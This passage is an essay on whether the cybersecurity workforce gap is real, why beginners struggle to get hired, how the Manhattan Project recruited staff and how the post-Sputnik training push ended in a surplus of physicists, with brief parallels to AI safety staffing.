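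### Do pay, vacancies and layoffs show a shortage?

Official data are some evidence of a real shortage in 2022. Between 1% and 2% of American cybersecurity workers were unemployed, on either the narrow or the broad definition, and information security analysts had a median salary of $112,000. But a single year's salary doesn't show whether relative pay was rising.

Official job forecasts are also much lower than the gap. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected employers to add 53,000 analyst jobs between 2022 and 2032, or 274,000 jobs across all nine occupations. ISC2 put the American gap for 2023 at about 480,000, so even the broader forecast for a whole decade was little more than half the number of workers ISC2 said employers already needed. The forecast could be too low, as the engineering forecasts of 1949 were, but it at least counts jobs that employers are expected to pay for.

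More recent evidence on pay is weak. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 20% of respondents had received no raise in the previous year, 57% had received between 1% and 9%, and 20% had received more than 10%. Without the same figures for comparable workers, we can't tell whether those raises reflect a shortage. Advertised pay suggests that some specialties may be scarcer. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* (2026) reports that median advertised pay for American security jobs requiring AI skills was 14.9% above the median for all security jobs. But those jobs may also be more senior, which would raise their pay even without a shortage.

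There is even less evidence on how long posts stay open. *AI can't fix cybersecurity's hiring problem* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that senior positions take the longest to fill, according to a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, which sells security training. That fits a shortage of experienced people and the trouble beginners have finding work. But senior posts take longer to fill in most fields, so the finding alone is weak evidence.

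Layoffs and hiring freezes are hard to reconcile with a general shortage. In 2025, 24% of ISC2's respondents reported security layoffs and 39% reported hiring freezes. The rates were highest at organizations with more than 10,000 staff, where 32% reported layoffs and 49% reported freezes. But a firm can lay off one kind of specialist while trying to hire another, so these figures don't rule out shortages in particular specialties.

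Employers advertised even less in 2026. CyberSN counted 235,786 American postings from January to September, the fewest for those months in its four years of data. The total was 26.4% below 2025, an unusually strong year. Zorz (2026), in *The cyber talent shortage?*, puts the fall from 2024 at about 4%. CyberSN's chief executive told Zorz that turnover among senior executives had paused some security hiring while new leaders reconsidered budgets. CyberSN's researchers could not tell whether demand had weakened or returned to normal, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (2026). The trend may differ elsewhere, since research for a Cisco-founded consortium found that demand across the G7 countries grew by 9.5% in the six months to March 2026.

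Together, the tests suggest that security staff were probably scarce around 2022 and that budget cuts have since eased the general shortage. Experienced people and some specialists may still be hard to find. None of the tests supports a deficit almost as large as the existing workforce.

### Who gains from a large gap?

Several organizations that publish shortage figures also sell something that a shortage makes more attractive. ISC2 sells certifications, and CompTIA, one of CyberSeek's partners, calls itself the leading provider of vendor-neutral IT training and certifications in its *Key employment metrics, market insights and the impact of AI* (2026). Students can take a large gap as a sign that a certificate will lead to a job.

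The newer emphasis on skills benefits the same businesses. *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (SANS Institute, 2026) reports that 60% of organizations considered not having the right staff a greater problem than not having enough, while 40% said the reverse. The two answers were only four points apart the year before. SANS concluded that the industry should stop counting open positions and invest in the skills of existing staff, who are SANS's customers. The conclusion may still be right, since ISC2's respondents also put skills first, but ISC2 has the same interest. CyberSN's report of falling demand is more persuasive in this respect, because a staffing firm has a commercial interest in reporting high demand.

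### Is unfunded need real?

The main argument that the gap is inflated is that employers have not budgeted for many of the 4.8 million missing posts. ISC2's defenders can reply that organizations face attacks whether or not they can pay for security staff. A hospital that can't afford a security team still has patient records to protect, but a count of funded posts would leave out that need.

That reply has some support in economics, because the employer doesn't bear the whole cost of a breach. Suppose an analyst costs $150,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a serious breach by one percentage point. If a breach would cost the firm $10 million, the analyst saves it an average of $100,000 a year, so the firm won't hire one. If the same breach would also cost customers $10 million, the total saving is $200,000 a year. That is more than the analyst costs, so the need is real even though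 the firm won't pay to meet it.

ISC2 has some evidence that understaffing does harm. In 2025, 72% of respondents agreed that cutting security staff significantly raises the risk of a breach. In 2024, organizations with critical or significant skills gaps were almost twice as likely to report a material breach as those with none. But the gaps may not have caused the breaches, since a breach can reveal missing skills. An organization can also lack skills without lacking people.

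The harder problem is how ISC2 gets the number. It asks staff in a survey how many colleagues they need, without asking them to consider the cost. To estimate need in the sense of the example, ISC2 would have to work out how much damage each additional worker prevents, and whether safer software would prevent it more cheaply. The survey answers are reasonable evidence that security teams feel stretched, but they don't reliably indicate how many people to train.

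Regulation can turn a need for workers into funded jobs. SANS reports that regulations affected hiring at 95% of organizations in 2026, up from 40% in 2025, although part of that jump may come from a change in the question or the sample. CyberSN's percentages imply a smaller change, with advertisements for governance, risk and compliance jobs rising from about 26,000 in the first nine months of 2023 to about 35,000 in the same months of 2026. Over the same period, advertisements for the engineers and analysts who run and monitor defenses fell from about 129,000 to 98,000. Much of the growth in compliance came from privacy and cybersecurity lawyers, according to Zorz. A law requiring AI companies to document and test their models could create AI safety jobs in the same way, but many of them might go to lawyers and auditors.

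## Why do beginners struggle to find cybersecurity jobs?

Many beginners want to train in cybersecurity, and if experienced staff are scarce, employers have a reason to train them. In July 2026 the US Defense Department opened applications for a one-year cybersecurity apprenticeship that required no experience and paid $22,584 a year. The department closed applications early after more than 15,000 people applied (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*). IT Brew's *Department of Defense internship program for cyber pros aims to correct balance* reports that in 2025 a department official put the department's shortage of cybersecurity professionals at more than 20,000.

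Private employers show a similar pattern. For its *Cybersecurity Hiring Trends Report* (2025), ISC2 surveyed 929 hiring managers in six countries in December 2024, and nearly 90% had open positions. Yet in ISC2's 2024 workforce survey, more than 30% of respondents had no entry-level colleagues on their teams and 15% had none with one to three years' experience, according to *Security Management*.

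The number of beginners competing for each post is hard to estimate. A former chair of ISC2's board wrote that recruiters often saw more than 1,000 applications on a job's first day, but added that candidates now use software to apply. If 1,000 people each apply for the same 200 posts, every employer receives 1,000 applications, even though there are only five candidates per post. A University of San Diego page that promotes degrees cites a much smaller figure from the data firm Lightcast, an entry-level worker surplus of roughly 10%. Even that surplus would leave some newcomers without work while employers complained of a shortage.

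### What employers ask of beginners

Some employers ask beginners for qualifications they cannot yet have. In ISC2's survey, 38% of managers said they required entry-level candidates to be Certified Information Systems Auditors, and 34% required the CISSP, ISC2's best-known certificate. Both require at least five years of professional experience. Lower requirements can also exclude new graduates. ISC2's *Step into Cyber* notes that many advertisements for junior posts list one to three years' experience or a certificate.

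The survey answers may exaggerate the problem. About 90% of the same managers would consider someone whose only qualification was previous IT work, and 89% would consider someone with only an entry-level certificate. Some probably named certificates they would like to see or knew by reputation. Degrees seem to matter less. AccessCyber's *We Reviewed 10,584 Cybersecurity Job Postings*, an undated blog post, found that fewer than 24% of the postings required an undergraduate degree.

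Beginners struggle to find jobs despite the shortage partly because managers are willing to hire IT workers. Of the 22% of managers who recruited from other departments of their own organization, 85% had taken people from IT and 68% from technical support. For these recruits, an "entry-level" security job is a second job in computing. A graduate who applies straight for such a job competes with people who already know the company's systems, and might do better to apply for the help-desk jobs those people leave.

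Senior security posts take the longest to fill, but hiring slows even one step above entry level. In ISC2's survey, 61% of managers said they usually filled entry-level posts within three months, but only 42% said the same of junior posts. In *Artificial Intelligence and Entry-Level Cybersecurity Jobs*, Ross (2025) compared the number of people holding several certificates with the demand for them, and found a surplus only at entry level. His chart is rough, and one of its demand figures is his own guess. But all the evidence suggests that experienced staff are scarcer than beginners, so the harder question is why employers don't turn more beginners into the experienced staff they lack.

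### Who pays for training?

Economists call training *general* if it makes a worker more productive at many firms. Most security training is general, because an analyst who has learned to investigate intrusions at a bank can do it at a hospital. The bank pays for the training, but the hospital can get the benefit by hiring the analyst away with a higher salary.

Suppose a firm pays a trainee $60,000 for a year. The training costs another $30,000 in courses and supervisors' time, and the trainee does $40,000 worth of work, so the firm loses $50,000. Once trained, the analyst does $110,000 worth of work a year. The firm pays $85,000 and gains $25,000 a year, but other firms would pay the analyst $100,000.

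| What happens after the training year | Firm's total gain or loss |
|---|---|
| The analyst leaves at once | −$50,000 |
| The analyst stays one year at $85,000 | −$25,000 |
| The analyst stays two years at $85,000 | $0 |
| The analyst stays three years at $85,000 | +$25,000 |
| The firm matches the outside offer, and the analyst stays three years at $100,000 | −$20,000 |

If the analyst either leaves right after training or stays three years at $85,000, the firm breaks even when the chance of staying is two in three, because 2/3 × $75,000 = $50,000. The firm could instead hire an experienced analyst at $100,000, who brings in $10,000 a year more than that salary from the start. After recruitment costs of about $5,000, the firm gains $25,000 over three years. This equals its gain from a trainee who stays three years after training, and the risk is much lower.

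Training is still worthwhile for the economy as a whole, because the analyst's yearly output rises by $70,000 at any employer. But a firm that loses its trainee gets none of that increase. Trainees could pay for their training by accepting low wages while they learn. At the Pentagon apprenticeship's salary, the firm in the example would lose only about $12,600 in the training year and recover it in six months. But few people can live on $22,584 without savings, and the Pentagon lets its apprentices take other jobs outside working hours.

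Training beginners probably costs employers more than ISC2's survey suggests. Of the hiring managers surveyed, 81% said an entry-level employee could handle tasks independently in less than a year. About 45% put the cost of training at between $1,000 and $4,999, and another 31% put it at less than $1,000. Those sums can hardly include supervisors' time, since two hours a week with a supervisor who costs $75 an hour comes to about $5,850 over nine months. The survey also covered only managers who already had entry-level or junior staff, so it missed employers who had decided that training beginners wasn't worth it.

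Even among these managers, nearly three in five worried about losing their junior staff. Half of the organizations offered no mentoring, citing reasons such as a lack of people able or willing to mentor (36%) and a lack of time (32%). Ross observes that by the time recruits become useful, their salaries are often below what other firms would pay them. These are opinions, and they don't show how many trainees leave. But the cost of training and the risk of losing the trainee together best explain why a shortage of experienced staff can persist alongside a surplus of beginners.

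### Credentials, budgets and AI tools

Employers may also doubt that a certificate or degree shows who can do the job. In ISC2's survey, 84% of organizations gave entry-level or junior candidates a practical assessment or test, which suggests that most don't rely on credentials alone. Software that polishes résumés makes written applications even less informative. ISC2's former chair concluded that this made certificates more valuable, but ISC2 sells them. The survey didn't compare the later performance of certified and uncertified recruits, which would be a fair test of the claim.

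Budget cuts make it even harder for beginners to find jobs. A manager who can afford only one new analyst will probably choose someone who can soon work alone. In ISC2's *Cybersecurity Workforce Study* (2025), 41% of respondents at the largest organizations reported promotion freezes, which can keep junior staff in the posts that beginners would otherwise fill. But budget cuts can't be the original cause, because ISC2 had already found in earlier surveys that employers were setting unrealistic requirements for beginners.

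AI may be a greater threat to beginners in the long run. Ross, a security consultant, lists tasks that AI tools can do or help with, such as telling real attacks from false alarms, stopping suspicious emails and gathering data after an incident. Beginners often do this work. Hiring managers told ISC2 that one reason to employ beginners was to relieve senior staff of routine tasks, and a tool that did the same would remove that reason. In the earlier example, if software could cheaply do the trainee's $40,000 worth of work, the firm's loss in the training year would rise from $50,000 to $90,000. The analyst would then have to stay more than three and a half years for the firm to break even.

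Ross admits that nobody can tell how much AI has contributed to the lack of beginners' jobs. His chart draws on a 2023 report, so the surplus of beginners probably predates most use of AI tools. Even in 2025, only 28% of ISC2's respondents had integrated such tools into their daily operations, according to Computer Weekly's *Constrained budgets left security teams short-handed in 2025* (2025). Respondents generally believed that AI helped with repetitive work rather than replacing people. But they all already worked in security, and they may not notice jobs that their employers never create. Evidence from 2025 may also understate what the tools do now. Ross mainly worries that firms that stop hiring beginners will have no experienced staff to recruit in five years.

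### CyberCorps before and after the hiring freeze

A government can itself pay for training and require graduates to work in the field for a set period in return. The CyberCorps Scholarship for Service, which the US government established in 2000, covers tuition and living costs for up to three years. Graduates must then do approved security work, mostly for federal agencies, for as long as they held the scholarship. If they don't start within 18 months, the scholarship normally becomes a loan.

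For most of its history the program worked well by its own measures. According to the National Science Foundation's *CyberCorps Scholarship For Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026), it had enrolled 6,146 students by October 2025, of whom 621 were still studying. About 97% of the others had graduated. The official placement rate was 95.3%, which excludes 410 graduates who were still looking for a post within the 18-month limit. Counting them as unplaced lowers the rate to 88%, although some may since have found work. Of graduates who started their first job between 2015 and 2025, about 80% did so within six months of graduating.

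Supervisors were mostly pleased with CyberCorps graduates, and 72% rated them above other graduates in similar positions. But the program chooses its students competitively, so their quality may come more from selection than from training. Retention was also fairly good. In a survey of 440 people who had completed their service one to eight years earlier, about half had stayed in their first position for at least three years. Their service obligation covered some of that time, which raises the figure, but the survey also counted moving to a different position at the same agency as leaving, which lowers it. There was no comparison group, so it is impossible to tell how many would have joined the government without the program.

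The program's main limitation was its size. It produced an average of about 220 graduates a year, and its 2025 budget was about $72 million. The Defense Department's scholarships for cybersecurity students were also expensive, at more than $100,000 a year each, according to a letter from senators published by Senator Gillibrand's office.

Federal hiring then fell by 55.6% in 2025, to 116,912 people, according to Pew figures quoted in *New Hiring Initiatives Target Early-Career Talent* (2026). Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025) reports that agencies including NASA canceled job offers to CyberCorps students from February. The program also canceled its next January career fair. At the previous one, 946 students had met representatives of 72 agencies.

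One student who already owed more than $100,000 would owe another $150,000 if the scholarship became a loan. Administrators reminded students that jobs with government contractors didn't count as service, so a graduate could protect federal systems for a contractor and still have to repay the full scholarship. More than 200 students organized to seek relief, according to CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them*, and the White House proposed cutting the program's funding by 65%.

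The program's recovery has been uneven. It paused new enrollment in the fall of 2025 and resumed it in January 2026. In December 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a major employer of CyberCorps graduates, announced 100 internships for the students, according to Route Fifty's *CISA opens 100 applications for CyberCorps students* (2025). The agency canceled them all the following April because its parent department had run out of approved funding, according to CyberScoop's *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse*.

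The government's personnel office planned to give graduates more time and said it was confident of placing nearly all eligible participants within a couple of months. It also opened another route through the US Tech Force, which hires technologists for two-year terms, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Opens Applications for New Cybersecurity Role*. The placement figures from October 2025 are too old to show whether either measure worked. Meanwhile, the program has added AI as a second subject and is now called CyberAICorps. MeriTalk's *NSF Announces First CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service Awards* (2026) reports that the first awards under that name went to 14 colleges and universities in July 2026.

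CyberCorps didn't protect graduates when the government stopped hiring, though it did protect the government when graduates left early. Some students told CyberScoop that each scholarship should come with a guaranteed job. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has also urged the government to reduce the uncertainty about hiring. The same risk exists wherever one organization pays for training and another pays the salaries. Graduates of AI safety fellowships, for example, will depend on employers' budgets after the training ends.

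### Programs without outcome data

The Pentagon apprenticeship is too new to have results, and completion, placement and retention figures can't be available before mid-2027. As a registered apprenticeship, it combines paid work with formal instruction under a government-approved plan. *DOW Opens Applications for Cyber Apprenticeship Program* (Jamison, 2026) describes two tracks, only one of which requires a degree. Apprentices take online courses, train in laboratories and work under experienced staff for 12 months. Those who finish become eligible for civilian posts but aren't guaranteed one. The 15,000 applications show that people want such training. In ISC2's survey, 46% of managers found early-career staff through apprenticeships, but the survey didn't report how many apprentices finished or stayed.

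*Skills-based hiring* means choosing people for what they can do rather than for their degrees. It could help people from two-year colleges, who CSET says may be ineligible for some federal jobs even when they have the technical skills. But dropping a degree requirement doesn't create jobs. If 100 beginners compete for 90 jobs, a practical test may give employers better staff and change which beginners miss out, but 10 still will. Skills-based hiring would reduce that number only if it made employers confident enough in their choices to hire more beginners.

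The NICE framework, named after the National Initiative for Cybersecurity Education, is a standard list of security work roles. Federal agencies use it to count their security staff, and curriculum designers use it to decide what to teach. It could help employers write job advertisements that match the work, for example by describing a monitoring job without asking for an auditor's certificate. The framework has no intake or graduates to count, so measuring its effect would mean comparing advertisements based on it with others to see whether employers asked for less experience and hired more beginners.

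## How did the Manhattan Project find its staff?

Cybersecurity employers often fill junior security posts with people who already work in computing. The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, found most of its scientists in a similar way. It had no time to train new physicists, so it recruited physicists from other work.

The Army set up the Manhattan District in August 1942 to run the project. In June 1944 its contractors had 125,310 employees, according to Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Most were building or operating factories. The table gives headcounts from the personnel volume of the Manhattan District's official history.

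| Month | Construction | Operations and research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1944 | 87,732 | 33,907 | 121,639 |
| June 1944 (peak) | 84,547 | 40,763 | 125,310 |
| December 1944 | 46,726 | 61,449 | 108,175 |
| May 1945 | 34,815 | 68,928 | 103,743 |
| December 1946 | 3,003 | 38,057 | 41,060 |

The official count groups scientists with plant operators, who far outnumbered them. Most operators worked at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where plants separated the kind of uranium needed for a bomb, or at Hanford in Washington State, where reactors made plutonium. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, had at most a couple of thousand contractor employees. The project used different methods to recruit senior scientists, junior technical staff, and construction and plant workers.

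### Senior scientists

In June 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist at Berkeley, became director of work on the bomb itself. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961) describes a meeting there later that month at which he and eight colleagues reviewed the theory. Nine universities and research institutes were soon running experiments. A university that signed a research contract could put its physicists to work on the bomb without anyone changing employer. But the scattered groups found it hard to work together, and by October the project's leaders had decided to create a single laboratory.

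The project also recruited scientists from other war research. Los Alamos National Laboratory's own history calls recruiting "extremely difficult", because most candidates already had important war work. The Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence had recruited many of the country's best physicists for a large radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Los Alamos took some of them, including Robert Bacher and Kenneth Bainbridge.

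The project also recruited refugees. Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Felix Bloch, who all attended the Berkeley meeting, had left Germany after the Nazis came to power. From late 1943, about two dozen scientists joined Los Alamos as part of a British mission. Some of them, such as Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, were also refugees who had settled in Britain.

Secrecy made personal recruiting important. Recruiters could explain the purpose of the work only to scientists, so administrators and technicians had to accept jobs without knowing where they would work or what the work was for. It helped if they trusted the person asking. According to the Nuclear Museum, Oppenheimer recruited his friend David Hawkins, who had trained as a philosopher, as an administrative aide.

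Senior physicists also knew one another's work, so they could judge a candidate without an examination or a certificate. But this method misses able people whom nobody in the group has met.

University scientists probably received the largest pay increases on the Manhattan Project. They gave up long vacations, book royalties and the freedom to choose their own research, and they worked beside better-paid colleagues from industry. The Manhattan District thought some of the salaries were too high but paid them because it couldn't succeed without these people. Goolsbee found that federal research money similarly raised scientists' pay, but on the Manhattan Project the money also helped move scientists to work the government considered more urgent.

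### The National Roster and the draft

Personal contacts were less useful for finding junior staff. Two federal agencies had started the National Roster of Scientific and Specialized Personnel, an index of people with technical training, in 1940. By November 1942 it had supplied 136,593 names in response to 1,590 requests from government, industry and agriculture, according to the National Academies' *Identifying the Veteran Population* (2025). By January 1946 it listed about 400,000 people.

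It is unclear how much the roster contributed to the bomb. The National Academies report that only a few people from it worked on the Manhattan Project, but they cite a 1944 article, written when nobody could discuss the project openly. The Manhattan District did use the roster to learn the education, work experience and military status of possible recruits. The roster was probably more useful for finding young specialists than senior physicists, who mostly knew one another already.

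The Army also wanted young specialists as soldiers. Local draft boards decided who could stay in a civilian job, and the project could not tell them what a man did because the work was secret. At first the District left most deferment requests to its contractors. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, intervened for only 31 young scientists and technicians before October 1943.

Then the draft rules tightened. In December 1943 the District set up a board of three Army officers to review deferment requests and began to support those it considered justified. Between January and May 1944 it secured deferments for 566 scientists under 22. The District explained that it needed young men because the work was so new that only recent graduates and a few professors knew anything about it.

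By the end of 1946 the District had approved 61,219 new and renewed applications for draft deferment, covering construction workers and plant operators as well as scientists. About 15,000 were for men whom the armed forces had rejected or would accept only for limited service. The District used these deferments to discourage absenteeism and keep the men from changing jobs. It recorded only one case in which a contractor lost a draft-eligible employee it needed.

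When a deferment was impossible, the Army could draft a man and send him back to his laboratory in uniform. It created the Special Engineer Detachment for this purpose in May 1943, with places for 334 enlisted men. Recruiters also searched Army camps, the Army's training courses at universities, and lists of graduating students. By August 1945 they had selected more than 3,500 scientific and technical men, and the authorized number of enlisted personnel later reached 6,032. Over 1,800 members of the detachment served at Los Alamos in 1945, and Oak Ridge had 1,176 at its peak. They worked as technicians, engineers and laboratory scientists, often beside civilians. Since soldiers couldn't resign, the detachment also kept junior staff from leaving for better offers.

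### Builders and plant workers

Construction unions supplied most of the skilled builders. Recruiters traveled between government employment offices to find laborers and trainee operators. From 1943, these offices in some regions sent suitable applicants to the project before offering them any other job, and the government later extended this priority to the whole country. An employee who left while the project still needed him could struggle to get another job for 60 days.

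Some skills were so scarce that ordinary recruiting failed. When Hanford and Oak Ridge needed 2,500 more electricians, the government, the electricians' union and the employers' association arranged for other firms to lend theirs for 90 days at a time. DuPont, a chemical company, and Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak, drew managers from their existing plants.

Most workers didn't know what they were making, so the project had to attract them with pay. A reactor operator at Hanford recalled that good wages were the only incentive, according to the Nuclear Museum. Black workers also found well-paid jobs, but they were segregated. Kattie Strickland, a janitor at Oak Ridge, could not live with her husband, who also worked on the project, although her white colleagues could live with their husbands.

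### How newcomers became useful quickly

In April 1943 Robert Serber, another physicist from the Berkeley meeting, gave five introductory lectures to the first scientists at Los Alamos. He began with the aim of building a practical weapon that released energy through a fast chain reaction. He then explained how much material the bomb might need, how to bring the pieces together, why it might explode too early and waste most of its energy, and what the laboratory still had to measure. Edward Condon turned the lectures into short notes, *The Los Alamos Primer*, which later arrivals could read.

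A few hours of lectures were enough because the listeners already understood physics and only needed to learn what was known about one problem. The Army normally protected secrets by telling people only what they needed for their own task. But the scientists, some of whom had seen that rule obstruct other war research, insisted on free discussion inside the laboratory. Hawkins and colleagues considered this discussion indispensable because physicists, chemists and engineers had to work together to solve problems that nobody could foresee.

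Operators at Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant received almost the opposite training. The plant's machines separated lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones by sending beams of charged atoms through a magnetic field, which bent the paths of the lighter atoms more sharply. Physicists from Berkeley ran the machines first and corrected early faults. Tennessee Eastman then trained operators, many of them young women just out of high school, to watch dials and turn knobs so that the readings stayed within set limits. They could do this without knowing that the material was uranium.

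The popular story that these operators outperformed the scientists comes from *The Road to Trinity* (1987), the memoir of Kenneth Nichols, the Army officer who ran the Manhattan District under Groves. Nichols recalled telling Lawrence, whose laboratory had developed the machines, that the young operators were producing more than his scientists. The two men agreed to a race, and Lawrence's side lost. Nichols thought the scientists wasted time investigating every small movement of the dials.

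Nichols was in a position to know, but he published the story more than 40 years later. His account is credible evidence that the operators won a contest, but without the production figures it does not show how much better they were. The explanation is plausible, because curiosity can slow down routine work. But the race tested only how well people ran machines that scientists had designed and made to work.

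Narrow training let the plant use its experts sparingly, but the plant still needed technically trained people. In 1944 the Navy lent it more than 140 junior officers with backgrounds in engineering, chemistry or physics, because Tennessee Eastman couldn't find enough qualified civilians.

### What the expansion cost

The project hired far more people than it ever employed at once. Wellerstein reads about 610,000 hires and over 560,000 departures from an official chart that runs to the end of 1946. He estimates about 485,000 of the hires came before the end of the war, or nearly four for every job at the project's peak. That estimate assumes the project replaced about 17% of its workers every month, and it counts people again if they were rehired.

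In the spring of 1944, turnover among construction workers at Hanford averaged 20% a month. Some of this was normal, since builders leave when a building is finished. But at that rate a site with 40,000 builders needs 8,000 recruits a month to stay the same size. Three workers resigned for every one the contractor dismissed, most often citing illness or a move elsewhere. When DuPont cut the working week from 58 hours to 48, turnover among critical trades rose sharply because workers lost overtime pay. Groves ordered a return to longer hours, which reduced turnover and made recruiting easier.

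Turnover was lower among operators at Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant, but in early 1945 it was still 6.6% a month, equivalent to replacing about four-fifths of the workforce over a year. The plant could cope because a new operator had little to learn. The same turnover among the scientists at Los Alamos would probably have been disastrous.

Reallocation also took people from other war work. When Los Alamos needed 190 machinists and toolmakers in late 1944, the District sent out teams of an Army officer, a recruiter and a security agent. The teams could take workers even from employers who were doing other urgent war work and objected, and they found the men within a month. These transfers did not add to the country's supply of skilled workers. Whether they were worthwhile depends on what the other employers would have produced, which is hard to know.

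The war also reduced the supply of new scientists. Professors left teaching to work in laboratories, and students who might have gone on to a doctorate went into the armed forces or war research. American universities awarded far fewer physics doctorates at the end of the war than at the start, though rapid growth afterward more than made up the loss. The Manhattan Project was only one cause, since radar research and the draft also took physicists and students.

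### What made it possible

The scientists at Los Alamos didn't know how to build a bomb when they arrived, and much of the work was research into unexplored questions. But they knew the bomb had to be ready for production by the time the plants had made enough uranium or plutonium to use in it. This shared goal made it possible to divide the work among specialists from different fields, and a test explosion could show whether they had succeeded.

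The project also had money and authority that few employers have. Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research office, decided that the chance of producing a bomb during the war justified an "all out" effort, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account by the physicist Henry Smyth. The project cost about $2 billion, a little under 1% of American spending on the war. Its priority over other employers, its power to borrow their staff and its influence on draft boards mattered as much as its budget. When those controls ended, the project's laboratories began to complain that they were poaching one another's staff.

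At the end of 1946, about 38,000 people still worked on the project in operations and research, and several of its laboratories continued under the new Atomic Energy Commission. The Department of Energy (2010) regards the project as the model for later American "big science", research with large teams and expensive machines.

The Manhattan Project could not have built a bomb by 1945 without an existing supply of physicists. Universities in America and Europe had trained them over decades, mostly for other purposes, so the project avoided a training lag longer than the war. AI companies save time in a similar way when they move their own engineers to safety work. But reallocation can't supply more experts than a country already has or can attract from abroad, and Los Alamos competed with radar research for them almost from the start.

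## Why did the post-Sputnik expansion end in a surplus of physicists?

The Manhattan Project relied on physicists whom universities had already trained. After the war the American government paid to train many more, and it expanded the effort after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. By 1971 far more young physicists were looking for work than employers wanted to hire. David Kaiser, a physicist and historian at MIT, traces this boom and bust in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (2012).

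### The misread Soviet figures

The alarm over Soviet training began before Sputnik. In 1955 Nicholas DeWitt, a Russian émigré at Harvard, published a long study of Soviet education. His count of degrees suggested that the Soviet Union was graduating two to three times as many students a year in science and engineering as the United States. DeWitt warned that many of the Soviet students took correspondence courses, that standards varied, and that the two countries' degrees were hard to compare. Alexander Korol, another émigré, wrote a similar study at MIT and refused to print the two countries' enrollment figures side by side because he expected readers to draw the wrong conclusion.

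Officials and journalists repeated the "two to three times" figure without the warnings, much as people later quoted ISC2's workforce gap without its caveat about unfunded posts. They also misread what DeWitt had counted. The ratio held only for engineering, agriculture and health combined, and it excluded science and mathematics. With agriculture and health removed and science and mathematics added, the Soviet lead shrank to about a tenth of its size, close to a tie. In physics, the same tables showed the United States ahead by two to one. DeWitt's book was not secret, so anyone could have checked these figures.

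Some leading physicists helped spread the claim. Isidor Rabi, who knew President Eisenhower from Columbia University, met him 11 days after the launch and urged him to use Sputnik as a reason to train more scientists. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, repeated the ratio in radio addresses. In a lecture at MIT, Kaiser (2020) described finding Bethe's typed script, which had penciled questions in the margin about where the ratio came from and how it had been computed, though Bethe still used it. Kaiser doesn't accuse the physicists of misconduct, since lobbying for their profession was part of their job.

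### The Education Act and the growth of physics

Congress responded with the National Defense Education Act, which Eisenhower signed in September 1958. It provided about $1 billion for education in fields the government considered important for defense. It paid for 7,000 graduate fellowships in its first four years, or about 1,750 a year. At the time, American universities awarded only about 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined.

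Kaiser concludes that the country's capacity to fund graduate students in the physical sciences rose by 70% overnight. That figure is probably too high, because some of the money went to other subjects, such as the study of foreign regions, and not every fellow completes a doctorate. But even half that increase would have been very large for a single law.

The act also came on top of an earlier boom. Between 1945 and 1951, the number of physics doctorates awarded each year doubled every 1.7 years, compared with every 18 years at the 1930s pace. Most of the money came from the military. In 1949, defense agencies and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied 96% of the funds for basic research in university physics, according to figures Kaiser takes from the historian Paul Forman. By 1954 their share was 98%, even though the government had since founded the civilian National Science Foundation.

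Universities expanded to use the money. The number of American institutions awarding doctorates in physics rose from 52 in 1950 to 78 in 1960 and 148 in 1970. The annual number of new doctorates roughly doubled during the 1960s, from about 700 to more than 1,400.

American policy appears to have been the main cause of the boom in physics doctorates. Population growth can't explain it, because the share of Americans in their late twenties was falling while physics doctorates were rising. Other countries with similar universities didn't have the same boom. In Britain, physics doctorates grew no faster than doctorates in general during the decade after Sputnik.

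### How the job market collapsed

The American Institute of Physics ran a register at physicists' meetings that matched job seekers with employers. Until the mid-1960s, it attracted more employers than job seekers. The table gives the register's figures for one annual meeting, from Strassenburg's *Supply and Demand for Physicists* (April 1970).

| Year | Job seekers | Openings | Job seekers per opening |
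|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 677 | 369 | 1.8 |
| 1967 | 895 | 617 | 1.5 |
| 1968 | 984 | 254 | 3.9 |
| 1969 | 1,285 | 234 | 5.5 |
| 1970 | 1,347 | 121 | 11.1 |

At another meeting in 1971, 1,053 job seekers registered for 53 jobs, or about 20 for each job. The trend is clear, but these ratios exaggerate the surplus. When jobs are scarce, people who would normally find work through their professors also register, and employers with plenty of direct applicants stop using the register.

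Surveys of new graduates suggest that most found work. In *On physics and employment of physicists in 1970*, H. William Koch, the institute's director, reported on 1,106 people who had just completed doctorates. In September 1970, 43% had regular jobs, 26% had temporary research posts and 24% had no offer. Of the 537 people in a follow-up in February 1971, only 35 were unemployed, while 181 had temporary research posts and 321 had regular jobs. A third of those with regular jobs were not making extensive use of their physics.

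Strassenburg believed that departments were using many temporary posts to keep their own graduates on until they found suitable work. In his survey, 47% of 1969 graduates held temporary research posts, compared with 28% of 1967 graduates. The comparison overstates the change, because the 1967 graduates had had two more years to find permanent jobs. But he was sure that regular funding for such posts had not increased, which supports his explanation.

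Students responded more slowly than employers. Physics doctorates rose by 40% between 1966 and 1968, just as openings were disappearing, and did not peak until 1971. About three-quarters of the people who finished in 1970 had spent at least five years in graduate school, so they had started when jobs were plentiful. By 1980 the annual number of physics doctorates had dropped 47% from its peak, while doctorates in all fields together fell by only 8%.

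### Why the fall was so abrupt

The main employers of physicists were colleges that needed teachers, federally funded research programs, and industry. Koch argued that the crisis was severe because demand from all three fell at once. He considered federal research money the most important source of demand, since 55% of physicists worked in research and development and the government paid for much of it.

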